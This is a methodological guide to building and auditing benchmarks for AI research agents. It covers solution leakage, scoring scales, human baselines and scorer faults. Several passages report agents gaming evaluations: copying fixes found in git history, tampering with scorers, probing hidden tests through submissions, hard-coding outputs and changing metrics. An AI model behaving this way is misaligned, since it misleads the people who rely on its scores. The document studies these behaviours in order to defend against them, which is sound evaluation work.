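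Earlier commits can give away the answer too. In one case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent searched the history before editing anything, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and followed it almost line by line. The paper warns that an older commit to a different file may also contain the answer. Its procedure checks out the chosen commit, deletes the whole history and starts a new one with a single commit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* suggests keeping the history up to the chosen commit. This is more realistic, because researchers consult old changes to understand code, but the builder has to check that the history doesn't contain the answer.

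A model may have memorised the public project even if the repository it is given is clean. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a framework for numerical computing, accepts any solution that behaves correctly, so memorising the official one is less of an advantage.

The builder can make remembered code less useful by changing its interfaces, the inputs and outputs that connect one part of a program to another. In the image library, the speed-up depends on knowing each image's final size in advance. The builder could make the training loop choose the size from the latest loss, so the old loader could no longer finish preparing images ahead of time. Renaming the loader's inputs would help much less, because an agent could correct the names in minutes. As with a changed objective, the builder should test whether the public solution still works after a few small repairs.

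The solution may also be in an installed copy of the library that is newer than the code the agent is editing, or in another package. For example, recent versions of PyTorch include Muon, so deleting that optimiser from a speedrun script does not hide it. The builder should search all installed packages for distinctive names from the known solution.

Downloads need the same check. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocks the agent's internet access except for an approved list of package registries. The agent can then install what it needs, but it can also download a later version of the project if the project publishes its releases in one of those registries. It is safer to install every necessary package beforehand, at a fixed version.

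The builder can look for remaining leaks by running the same agents in the original and cleaned environments, with identical working files. If scores fall in the cleaned environment by more than they normally vary between runs, the agents were probably using the leaked material. Searching the transcripts for commands such as `git log -p` and `git show` can reveal an agent that found the answer but failed to apply it.

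Cursor says these restrictions are one reason it prefers to test agents on code that was never public, where they can use the same tools as in real work. The argument is reasonable, though Cursor has a commercial interest in its own benchmark. Existing private code can be as realistic as an open-source project without having a public answer. The builder needs the owner's permission and still has to remove the project's internal history.

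### Research that is not yet public

Once a model has trained on a published paper, it may be able to reproduce the solution to a task based on that paper, such as those in ResearchGym. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this with their two unpublished NeurIPS questions. They call the method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* credits the idea to some of the paper's co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute.

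One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. For the other, the agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when a model such as TabPFN becomes less accurate on new, unlabelled data. Such models make predictions for a table from labelled example rows, without further training.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without suggesting a promising approach and helped set the budgets. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. An author of each original paper graded the agent's paper using a conference review form.

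| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work well. The reviewer called this a fallacy of "proof by example". The other agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it. That agent's reviewer considered this potentially circular. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and ability to run hundreds of hours of GPU experiments.

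The TabPFN agent's detector beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data, with an AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On real changes, its AUROC fell to 0.60. The reviewer also noticed that the agent had written its own version of one of the published methods, although the original code was available. An automatic scorer that used only the artificial changes would have missed both problems and might have given the agent a better result.

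Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail both of these a quarter of the time. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors gave a median probability of 30% that the agent's paper would receive at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, both papers would be rejected about half the time. The low grades and similar faults are more informative than the number of rejections.

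Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, but two were pilots without extended reasoning, and they did not consider the results good enough for the authors to review. The fifth run repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program and showed many of the same faults, including experiments too small to support their conclusions. The instructions required every agent to produce a paper, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to write up its failure as a negative result.

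The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. One remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own team's work, a comment he would have left out of a real review. Members of the core team were also known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Anonymous reviewers would avoid some of these biases but might know less about the question, and their decisions are unreliable too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

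The paper on personality traits became public soon after the experiments. The TabPFN paper was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs, which outsiders would need to check the verdict. But they printed both questions and both reviews, and the TabPFN review confirms that the signals the agent tried don't work. A later agent could use that information even if the original paper never appears. The agents also sent drafts to outside AI reviewing services during the experiment, which gave other organisations copies of the work. Anyone who repeats the method needs new papers and new authors.

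### Live competitions

An ongoing competition provides an unsolved problem, a scorer and human competitors, and researchers don't have to review anything. *CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that entered eight ongoing Kaggle competitions. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model and had up to 24 hours and one graphics card for each entry. It submitted its predictions to Kaggle and received the following rankings.

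| Competition | Rank | Teams | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | 13.2% |

CoMind ranked in the top 7.35% on average on live leaderboards, where other teams could still improve. Kaggle also usually decides the final ranking on test data that the live leaderboard leaves out, so an entry that overfits the visible part can drop.

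Many partial solutions were public, although the final answers were not. CoMind could read code that other contestants had shared, and it beat the best shared program in five of the eight competitions. In the other three, submitting the best shared program unchanged would have scored at least as well as CoMind did. One of these was Impostor Hunt, where CoMind ranked 26th of 1,037 teams. An evaluator should therefore compare the agent with the best public entry as well as with the average contestant.

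Li and colleagues also ran CoMind on MLE-bench's 75 past competitions, giving it only discussions and code from before each deadline. Evaluators can repeat these tests, unlike a live competition, but the risk of contamination returns. CoMind beat 92.6% of competitors in live competitions and 66.8% in a set of 20 past ones. If it had depended on remembered solutions, it should have done worse in the live competitions. This is only weak evidence that it didn't rely on memory, because the competitions were different and CoMind had at most five hours for each of the past ones.

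### Matching the source to the purpose

The table lists a suggested source for each of five common purposes. A builder can also combine sources, for instance by adding a newly written component to an adapted repository and making that component the subject of the task.

| Purpose | Required lifetime of the task | Available labour | Suitable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing successive models on the same problem | Years, with strict secrecy | Engineers to write and maintain the code, and colleagues to try it | New code |
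| Testing work in a large, realistic codebase | Short if the solution is already public, longer if the builder sets an unsolved problem | An engineer to clean the repository and someone who knows the project | Adapted open-source code |
| Testing realistic work with ordinary tools and web access | As long as the owner keeps the code private | An engineer who knows the code, with the owner's permission | Existing private code |
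| Judging open-ended research | Until the paper or the evaluation becomes public | Authors who can write the question and spend days on a review | Unpublished research |
| Checking whether results on past competitions hold for new ones | Until the competition closes | Little, because the host supplies the data and scorer | A live competition |

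## Proving the task solvable and setting its scale

A task with new code or an invented rule has neither the leaderboard of a live competition nor the published result of an adapted paper, so nobody can tell whether a loss of 2.6 is good. Its builders have to show that an agent could improve on the starting solution, then decide how much improvement deserves a high score.

### Evidence that the task is solvable

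The most direct evidence that a task is solvable is a reference solution that runs on the agent's machine, within the agent's budget, and passes the real scorer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends a reference solution for every task because it also checks that the scorer accepts a correct answer. For a machine learning task, the builders should train the reference solution with several random seeds. If its loss averages 2.50 and the pass mark is also 2.50, the reference solution will fail about half the time.

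Where a task builds on existing research, known methods can serve as references. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) describes 140 tasks in which the agent must improve one component of a machine learning system. The agent can edit only the code needed to implement the established strong methods. Lyu and colleagues include at least three of these methods in each task and revise the task if any of them fails to reproduce its published result. If they shrink an experiment to save compute, the methods must still rank in their published order.

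These checks can expose a faulty training loop or a rule that blocks a legitimate method, but they don't show that a better method exists. Lyu and colleagues give the agent complete code for the known methods, so an agent that fails to beat them may have attempted something impossible.

A reference solution also comes from people who know the answer. If a task relies on a private convention, such as dividing by 235, its builders can solve it easily even though no agent could discover the convention. To guard against this, a second expert attempts a blind solve, using only what the agent will receive. One success shows that a person can solve the task in the time the expert took. A failure is less informative, because the expert may lack a particular skill.

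A success by an agent takes less effort to obtain, but someone must read the transcript to rule out an unintended solution. Many runs may be necessary. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing all of 64 attempts and an 8% chance of failing all of 128. A builder who keeps only tasks that some agent has solved will also discard those that could be used to measure stronger agents later.

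A theoretical bound shows the maximum possible improvement. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) calculates one for kernels, the small programs that do individual calculations on a graphics card. A kernel can't finish until the card has done all the arithmetic and the memory has moved all the data, so the bound is the longer of those two times.

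Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations and moves about 0.2 GB of 32-bit numbers. On a card that does 100 trillion operations and moves 2,000 GB per second, the arithmetic takes 1.4 milliseconds and the data transfer takes 0.1 milliseconds, so the lower bound on run time is 1.4 milliseconds. An agent could beat this bound by switching to 16-bit numbers, which many cards process faster. The builder should fix the precision or calculate the bound for the lowest precision allowed.

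If the starting solution already runs at 95% of such a bound, the task has almost no room for improvement. However, the bound does not prove that anyone can get close to it. For a hidden-rule dataset, the ceiling set by label noise can be used in the same way.

### The normalised score

Raw results in different units are hard to compare, so builders often convert them to a normalised score:

*s* = (*x* − *x*_start) / (*x*_ref − *x*_start)

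Here *x* is the agent's result, *x*_start the starting solution's and *x*_ref the reference solution's. With a starting loss of 3.0, a reference of 2.5 and a result of 2.6, *s* = (2.6 − 3.0) / (2.5 − 3.0) = 0.8, so the agent achieved 80% of the reference's improvement. A negative score means the agent made the starting solution worse, and a score above 1 means it beat the reference.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *MLRC-BENCH* for seven research competitions, with the top human entry set at 100. Both ends of the scale have to be measured on the same test data. Where Zhang and colleagues could not use the original test set, they made a new one and rescored the top entry on it if they could reproduce that entry.

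Very low scores can distort an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had or tied for the best score on four of the seven competitions, but its average was −5.2 because it scored −94.7 on one. Counting that result as 0 would raise the average to 8.3. In *NatureBench* (2026), which compares agents with published results on 90 tasks, a few large shortfalls also pulled every agent's mean far below its median. Builders should therefore report the mean, the median and the scores for individual tasks.

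Lyu and colleagues use a bounded scale to avoid extreme scores at the top. The worst known method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. When a metric has no theoretical bound, their formula is equivalent to 2 / (1 + 3⁻ˢ) − 1, where *s* is the ordinary linear score, normalised between those two methods. If the two methods have losses of 3.0 and 2.5, a loss of 2.6 scores 0.41. A loss of 2.0 scores 0.80, whereas its linear score would be 2.0.

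### Weak references and logarithmic scales

A weak reference inflates every score. If the builders had stopped at a loss of 2.8 instead of 2.5, the agent's 2.6 would score 2.0 instead of 0.8, and another agent's 2.9 would score 0.5 instead of 0.2. The ranking of the agents would not change, but the task would count two and a half times as much in an average over several tasks. Readers might also conclude that the first agent had done twice as well as an expert. A poor starting solution also inflates scores. With a starting loss of 4.0 and the original reference, the agent's 2.6 would score 0.93.

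Even professional code can be a weak reference, and some of it is much easier to beat than the rest. *KernelShift* (2026) compares agents' kernels with expert ones on an Arm server processor. The expert kernels from two libraries, ncnn and llama.cpp, reached only 7–8% of the theoretical speed limit, and the best agents' kernels reached two to three times that. The expert kernels from a third library, KleidiAI, reached 43% and beat every agent's.

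*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) instead scores how much of the gap between a baseline and the hardware limit an agent closes. This gives a fixed target, but a linear scale can still make the result look better than it is. Suppose a kernel starts at 10 milliseconds, an expert gets it down to 4, an agent gets it down to 1.6, and the hardware limit is 0.3. The table shows four ways to score the agent.

| Top of the scale | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
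|---|---|---|
| Expert's kernel, 4 ms | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Hardware limit, 0.3 ms | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The linear score of 0.87 makes the agent look nearly finished, although its kernel is still more than five times slower than the limit. A logarithmic scale replaces each time with its logarithm before applying the formula, so every halving of the time earns the same credit. This is fairer when each halving takes about as much work as the previous one. A linear scale is better when the absolute saving matters, as when the task is to cut a monthly computing bill.

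Accuracy near 100% raises the same problem. According to *AI Research Preference Models*, AIRS-Bench transforms a result *x* into −log₁₀|*x* − *x*_opt|, where *x*_opt is the best possible value. Improving accuracy from 90% to 99% then increases the score as much as improving it from 99% to 99.9%, because both cut the errors by a factor of ten.

The logarithmic score has no finite value at the optimum. In *AIRA_2* (2026), some AIRS-Bench scores were infinite because one run had reached the best possible result, usually through an unfair solution. The builder also has to know the optimum to calculate the score. For the language model with a loss of 2.6, it would be 0.74 if the lowest achievable loss were 2.0 and 0.61 if it were 2.4. The lowest achievable loss on real text is usually unknown, so the linear score is easier to defend.

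### Human baselines

A human baseline shows what a qualified person can do without knowing the answer. METR has published its method for baselining in unusual detail. Its HCAST suite (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR timed people on them.

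METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same environment as the agents and could earn bonuses for success and speed. METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating. Kwa and colleagues used 286 of about 460 attempts, leaving out failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

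They took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task. For times of 2 and 8 hours, this is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary mean is 5. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very slow attempts, and it predicted AI models' success better.

Counting only successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. If two people finish in 3 and 4 hours and two others give up after 8, the recorded length is about 3.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues left out failures because their payments encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to another task. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so they think those lengths may be too low.

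Many machine learning tasks have no natural end, because the loss can always fall a little further. Kwa and colleagues describe a different way to set the pass mark for RE-Bench, another METR benchmark. Participants had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the pass mark was the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Participants could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

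A builder should give people the same instructions, hardware, internet access and time limit as the agent, and should state whether people may use AI tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent can fit more attempts into the same eight hours unless training runs take up most of the time. Reporting the GPU hours each side used makes the comparison easier to interpret.

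The choice of people matters as much as the conditions. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a METR codebase on a few real issues and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR therefore recommends reading its task lengths as times for a new employee or a freelancer. To compare an agent with an established research team, a builder needs to time people who already know the code.

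*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists details that would also be useful here, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, their results, and any differences from the AI test. With few participants, the builder can report every result. Suppose three people reach losses of 2.45, 2.6 and 2.9 on the earlier task. Their scores are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.7. An agent that scores 0.75 is above the mean but outscores only one of the three people.

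Few long tasks have measured human baselines. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the other 26. The previous version of the suite had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times.

A builder can estimate how long a task would take a person from similar tasks with measured times, or from QA runs, in which a person tries the task with the agent's resources to find its faults. METR's *Specification* asks task writers to list the steps of a solution, say which are hard, and give the time and cost for a person. If people later complete some of the tasks, the builder can measure how accurate the estimates were.

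METR (2026) made that comparison in March and found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task estimated at 8 hours could easily take anywhere from 2 to 32. For single human attempts, the factor was about 3. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce it to about 1.7 if their errors were independent. METR also warned that it probably overestimated most of its longest tasks, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high.

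### How hard the tasks should be

The right difficulty depends on whether the tasks are for training or evaluation. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted training tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model may start to solve the 0% tasks as it improves, and the developer might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

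These numbers follow from how the training works. Algorithms such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce what the better ones did. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 8 attempts contains a success 15% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 73% of the time. A developer who can run more attempts per task can therefore use harder tasks.

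An evaluator has to compare weak and strong agents, including future ones, so it needs tasks with a wider range of difficulty. METR wants that difficulty spread fairly evenly. If ten tasks each take a person four hours, agents may fail nearly all of them for several generations and then suddenly pass nearly all of them. Ten tasks that take a person from fifteen minutes to several days would show progress more gradually.

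A task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't rank the current agents. *TeamBench* (2026) required the pass rates of different models to differ by at least 10 percentage points on a task, and 58 of its 90 tasks met this standard. But deleting all the others also removes the hard tasks that might distinguish the next models. It is better to keep those hard tasks if there is independent evidence that they are solvable.

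When a suite has few hard tasks, a handful of them can change the result substantially. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was about 12 hours on the full suite of 228 tasks and about 7 hours without the 34 public ones. METR attributed almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and the previous model on the public tasks to the five RE-Bench tasks. It suspected that the difference reflected how much a few tasks can affect the result, and it found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them.

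Builders can fill gaps by making easier versions of hard tasks. METR suggests giving the agent more guidance, providing part of the solution or lowering the requirements. In the language-modelling example, an easier version could name the component to change or set the target at 2.8 instead of 2.5.

### When every run fails

Anthropic advises developers that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, such as 100, the task is usually broken. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

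That advice is weaker for research tasks, which builders often design to be too hard for current agents. An agent can also fail every attempt by chance. With a true pass rate of 1%, it fails 100 attempts in a row 37% of the time. The builder therefore needs evidence other than the pass rate to show that the task is solvable.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) recommends publishing evidence that the task is solvable for every task that all agents fail. This evidence includes a working reference solution, an empty submission that fails, and proof that the agent can reach the necessary services. The empty submission matters because a scorer that accepts everything would also accept the reference solution. These checks have to run in the agent's environment, since a reference solution that works on the builder's computer may fail there because a package is missing or the graphics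 card has less memory.

Raw results often help distinguish a hard task from a broken one. If the losses range from 2.6 to 2.8 and the pass mark is 2.5, the agents can train models and the task is probably just hard. If every run ends with the same error message or a score of exactly zero, the builder should suspect the environment or the scorer. The builder can also try an easier version. If agents pass with a target of 2.8, the data, training code and scorer must all work well enough to produce a valid result.

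Someone then has to read the transcripts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit that sorted 150 failed runs into real failures by the agent, correct work that the scorer rejected, broken tasks, and cases without enough evidence to decide. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for telling agent failures from broken tasks. An agent is at fault if it ignores a clear instruction or wastes its time. But if the tests require something that the agent could not learn from the instructions, the files or ordinary knowledge of the field, the task is at fault, even if the agent also made other errors.

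If nobody has solved the task blind and the transcripts don't show whether it is solvable, the builder can keep it for further study but should not count agents' failures as evidence that they lack the ability.

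## Finding bugs and unintended solutions

Even a solved task can have faults that distort its scores, but new tasks usually have more because fewer people have used them and reported problems. If builders keep a task secret to protect its novelty, most of the people who might have found its faults never see it. A published solution also helps expose a faulty scorer. If a method that should reach 90% accuracy gets 45%, the builder knows that something is wrong. On a task with no known solution, 45% could just mean that the problem is hard.

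Heavily used benchmarks can still have faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks against two conditions. The first is that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The second is that the scorer should report success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the first condition, and seven violated the second.

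### Four kinds of fault

Some tasks are impossible, for example because the starting script needs 60 GB of graphics memory when the agent's card has 40 GB, or because the target accuracy is above the ceiling set by label noise. A task can also become impossible after release. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

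Tight limits can also block some good approaches but not others. When Anthropic gave agents five times as much memory on 227 software problems, their scores rose by 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic expected a small effect because these problems need few resources, unlike most model training.

Ambiguous instructions are another fault. If a task supplies a validation set without saying what it is for, one agent may train on it while another assumes this is forbidden, and their scores will differ for that reason. According to Anthropic, several of METR's tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the scorer passed only those that exceeded it. A model could therefore fail after following the instruction, or pass because it ignored the target and kept optimising. As a standard, Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a submission passes.

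Scorers can reject good work. For example, a scorer written for a fixed list of layer names will crash if the agent adds a layer. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published results, marked "96.12" as wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after Anthropic fixed problems with the grading, the instructions and some results that were impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic also switched to a less restrictive agent program, so the fixes may not explain the whole gain.

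Scorers can also give bad work a high score. Suppose the agent has to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the scorer tests only negative inputs, code that always returns zero will pass. KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics cards, had a less obvious version of this flaw. It tested each program on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the arrays. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

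An unintended solution is a way to get a high score without doing what the builder wanted to measure. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such behaviour in 5 of 12 pilot tasks, where an agent had to improve a published scientific model using the original code and data. The paper describes four kinds: reporting only favourable results, using test data to guide decisions, changing the metric, and hard-coding the final outputs. An agent can do these things without intending to cheat, because research code often lacks a clear metric, a fixed data split or complete scripts.

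Clearer instructions would remove some but not all of these opportunities. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark also gives agents a precise target to optimise.

Impossible tasks and overly strict scorers lower scores, while lenient scorers raise them. A suite with both kinds of fault can have a plausible average even though many individual results are wrong.

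### The QA run

METR normally required a QA run before it accepted a task from an outside contributor, and METR's *Quality Assurance* explains how to do one. The tester should be fairly skilled in the field, but must not be the task's author or know more about the solution than the prompt reveals. The tester gets the same software, files, instructions and restrictions as the agent, such as a ban on internet access.

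Testers log their progress at regular intervals, such as every 30 minutes, and save their code as they go. Builders can later use the saved versions to start an agent partway through the task. At the end, testers answer review questions.

A QA run may not be a valid human baseline. METR encourages testers to use AI tools to finish faster, as long as nobody will train a model on their data. It also tells them to stop timing themselves while a model trains. A tester who logs six hours may have waited another ten for training runs, and an agent's time limit would normally include those ten hours.

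When a full attempt would take too long, METR accepts a shorter version of the test. The tester reads the instructions, explores the files and tools, and describes an approach, then works through the task with hints or partial solutions. This should reveal a missing file or a confusing instruction, but it may not reveal a fault that affects only strong submissions, such as a scorer that runs out of memory when it loads a large model.

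Even a full QA run can miss unintended solutions, because a tester who works honestly has no reason to look for them. The builder can ask a second person to try to get the highest possible score without doing the intended work.

### Submissions with predictable scores

METR also recommends testing the scorer with an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available. The builder should write down the expected scores beforehand. Suppose the task is to sort 1,000 test images into ten equally common classes, and the scorer measures accuracy. The agent submits a file with an image number and a class in each row.

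| Submission | Expected result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An empty file | An error message | The scorer gives credit for missing work |
| The same class for every image | 10% | The classes are uneven, or the scorer calculates accuracy wrongly |
| Random classes | Usually 8–12% | The scorer accepts wrong answers |
| The unchanged starting solution | The accuracy that the builder recorded | The agent's environment differs from the builder's |
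| The reference solution's answers, with the rows in another order | The reference solution's usual accuracy | The scorer ignores the image numbers |
| The reference solution's answers, assigned to random images | About 10% | The scorer does not match answers to images |

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer. The empty responses passed because some requests were impossible to fulfil, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counted an unchanged database as success.

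An agent could also score well on a machine learning task by guessing. Suppose it has to decide whether each of 50 training sets contains copies of test examples, and 40 of the sets are clean. An agent that always answers "clean" would score 80%. Asking for the row numbers of the copies would make guessing much harder. METR suggests a similar change for a digital forensics task, replacing a yes-or-no question with a search for a random string of ten characters.

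### Keeping the scorer out of reach

An agent that can edit the scoring code or read the test labels can score well without building a good model. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested both weaknesses on three machine learning tasks with two language models. The agents tried to tamper with the scorer in about half of the runs, although nobody had scripted them to. Locking the scoring code stopped the tampering but increased the median run time by about 25–31%. In tests with scripted attacks, locking the code alone or protecting the data alone blocked only one kind of attack, so a builder needs both defences.

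Hiding the labels may not be enough if the agent can see the test inputs. An agent that has to train an image classifier could look at the test images and label them itself. METR therefore recommends that the agent submit the classifier, which the scorer runs on data that the agent can't access.

After their pilot, Zhong and colleagues split the work among three agents. The first improves the model and sees only the training and validation data. The second runs the submitted model on the hidden test set, and the third reads the transcript for signs of cheating. They tested four agents this way on a new set of 25 tasks, and the auditing agent flagged none of the runs.

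They also tested auditing agents from three model families. The agents caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, and people agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs. This is good evidence that the auditors recognise familiar kinds of cheating, but the test could not include cases that nobody had noticed. Zhong and colleagues had also repaired the data splits and scripts of their tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separation alone.

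Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier attempts. Builders should also treat submitted code as untrusted. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests. Running submissions in a separate environment and returning only a score would limit what an agent can learn this way.

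### Repeated runs and transcripts

Agents often find unintended solutions that people miss, but not in every run. If an agent has probability *p* of finding a particular loophole in each independent run, the chance that it misses the loophole in all *n* trial runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, this chance is about 36% for 20 runs and 4.6% for 60 runs.

| Share of runs that find the loophole | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Chance that 60 runs miss it | Chance that 300 runs miss it |
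|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |

If each of 100 tasks has a loophole that agents find in 5% of runs, about 36 of the loopholes would still be undiscovered after 20 runs per task. The same arithmetic applies to Zhong and colleagues' test, which flagged no cheating. If each of their four agents attempted each task once, the test covered 100 runs. A cheating rate of 3% would produce no flags in 100 runs about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out occasional cheating.

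The calculation also assumes that someone notices the loophole whenever an agent uses it. If reviewers notice it only half the time, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of missing it in 60 runs is 22%. The rate also depends on the agent. A later model may find a loophole far more often than the model used in the trial runs, so builders should repeat the test with each new generation of models.

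Asking some agents to look for loopholes could reduce the number of runs needed to find one. If it raised the chance of finding a particular loophole from 5% to 20% per run, 14 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it, instead of 59. These agents should work in an isolated copy of the task, and their scores should not count towards the evaluation.

Unexpected results are the first place to look for bugs and shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a task is impossible when agents keep failing it even though it should be easy, and they suspect a shortcut when agents succeed only on hard tasks. They applied this idea to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where agents consistently passed the check for one type of attack. The agents could reach a restricted server without carrying out the attack. Blocking this access lowered their success rates by 10%.

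Someone still has to read the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't take scores at face value until a person has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. The builder should read high-scoring runs as well as failures, because an unintended solution looks like a success in the results. A random sample of ordinary runs is also useful, since an agent may use a loophole that raises its score only slightly.

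A repair can introduce a new fault, so the builder should resubmit the test files and repeat some of the agent runs. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a scorer for loopholes takes "many many iterations".

### What audits of large benchmarks found

Three audits published in 2026 found many faults in mathematics and coding problems that had passed expert review. The audits differed in how they chose what to examine.

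| Benchmark | Problems in the set | Problems selected for close review | Faulty problems | Faulty share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | All | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, reviewed by agents with a researcher's final judgement | 731 | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, reviewed by engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |

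FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. This share may be higher partly because it includes non-fatal errors. The 12 June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

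OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported faults in 82 of 138 audited problems (59.4%). OpenAI had chosen those problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, which made faults more likely, so the 59.4% rate can't be extended to the full benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 problems were not audited.

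At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others. The remaining 7 faulty problems had other faults.

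Reviewing the problems that a model often failed is a good way to find scorers that reject correct work, but a poor way to find scorers that accept wrong work. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI instead flagged problems based on the instructions, the tests and the agents' attempts. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports overly strict tests, missing requirements and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, and they chose incomplete testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, while the agents' review found it in only 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had not flagged.

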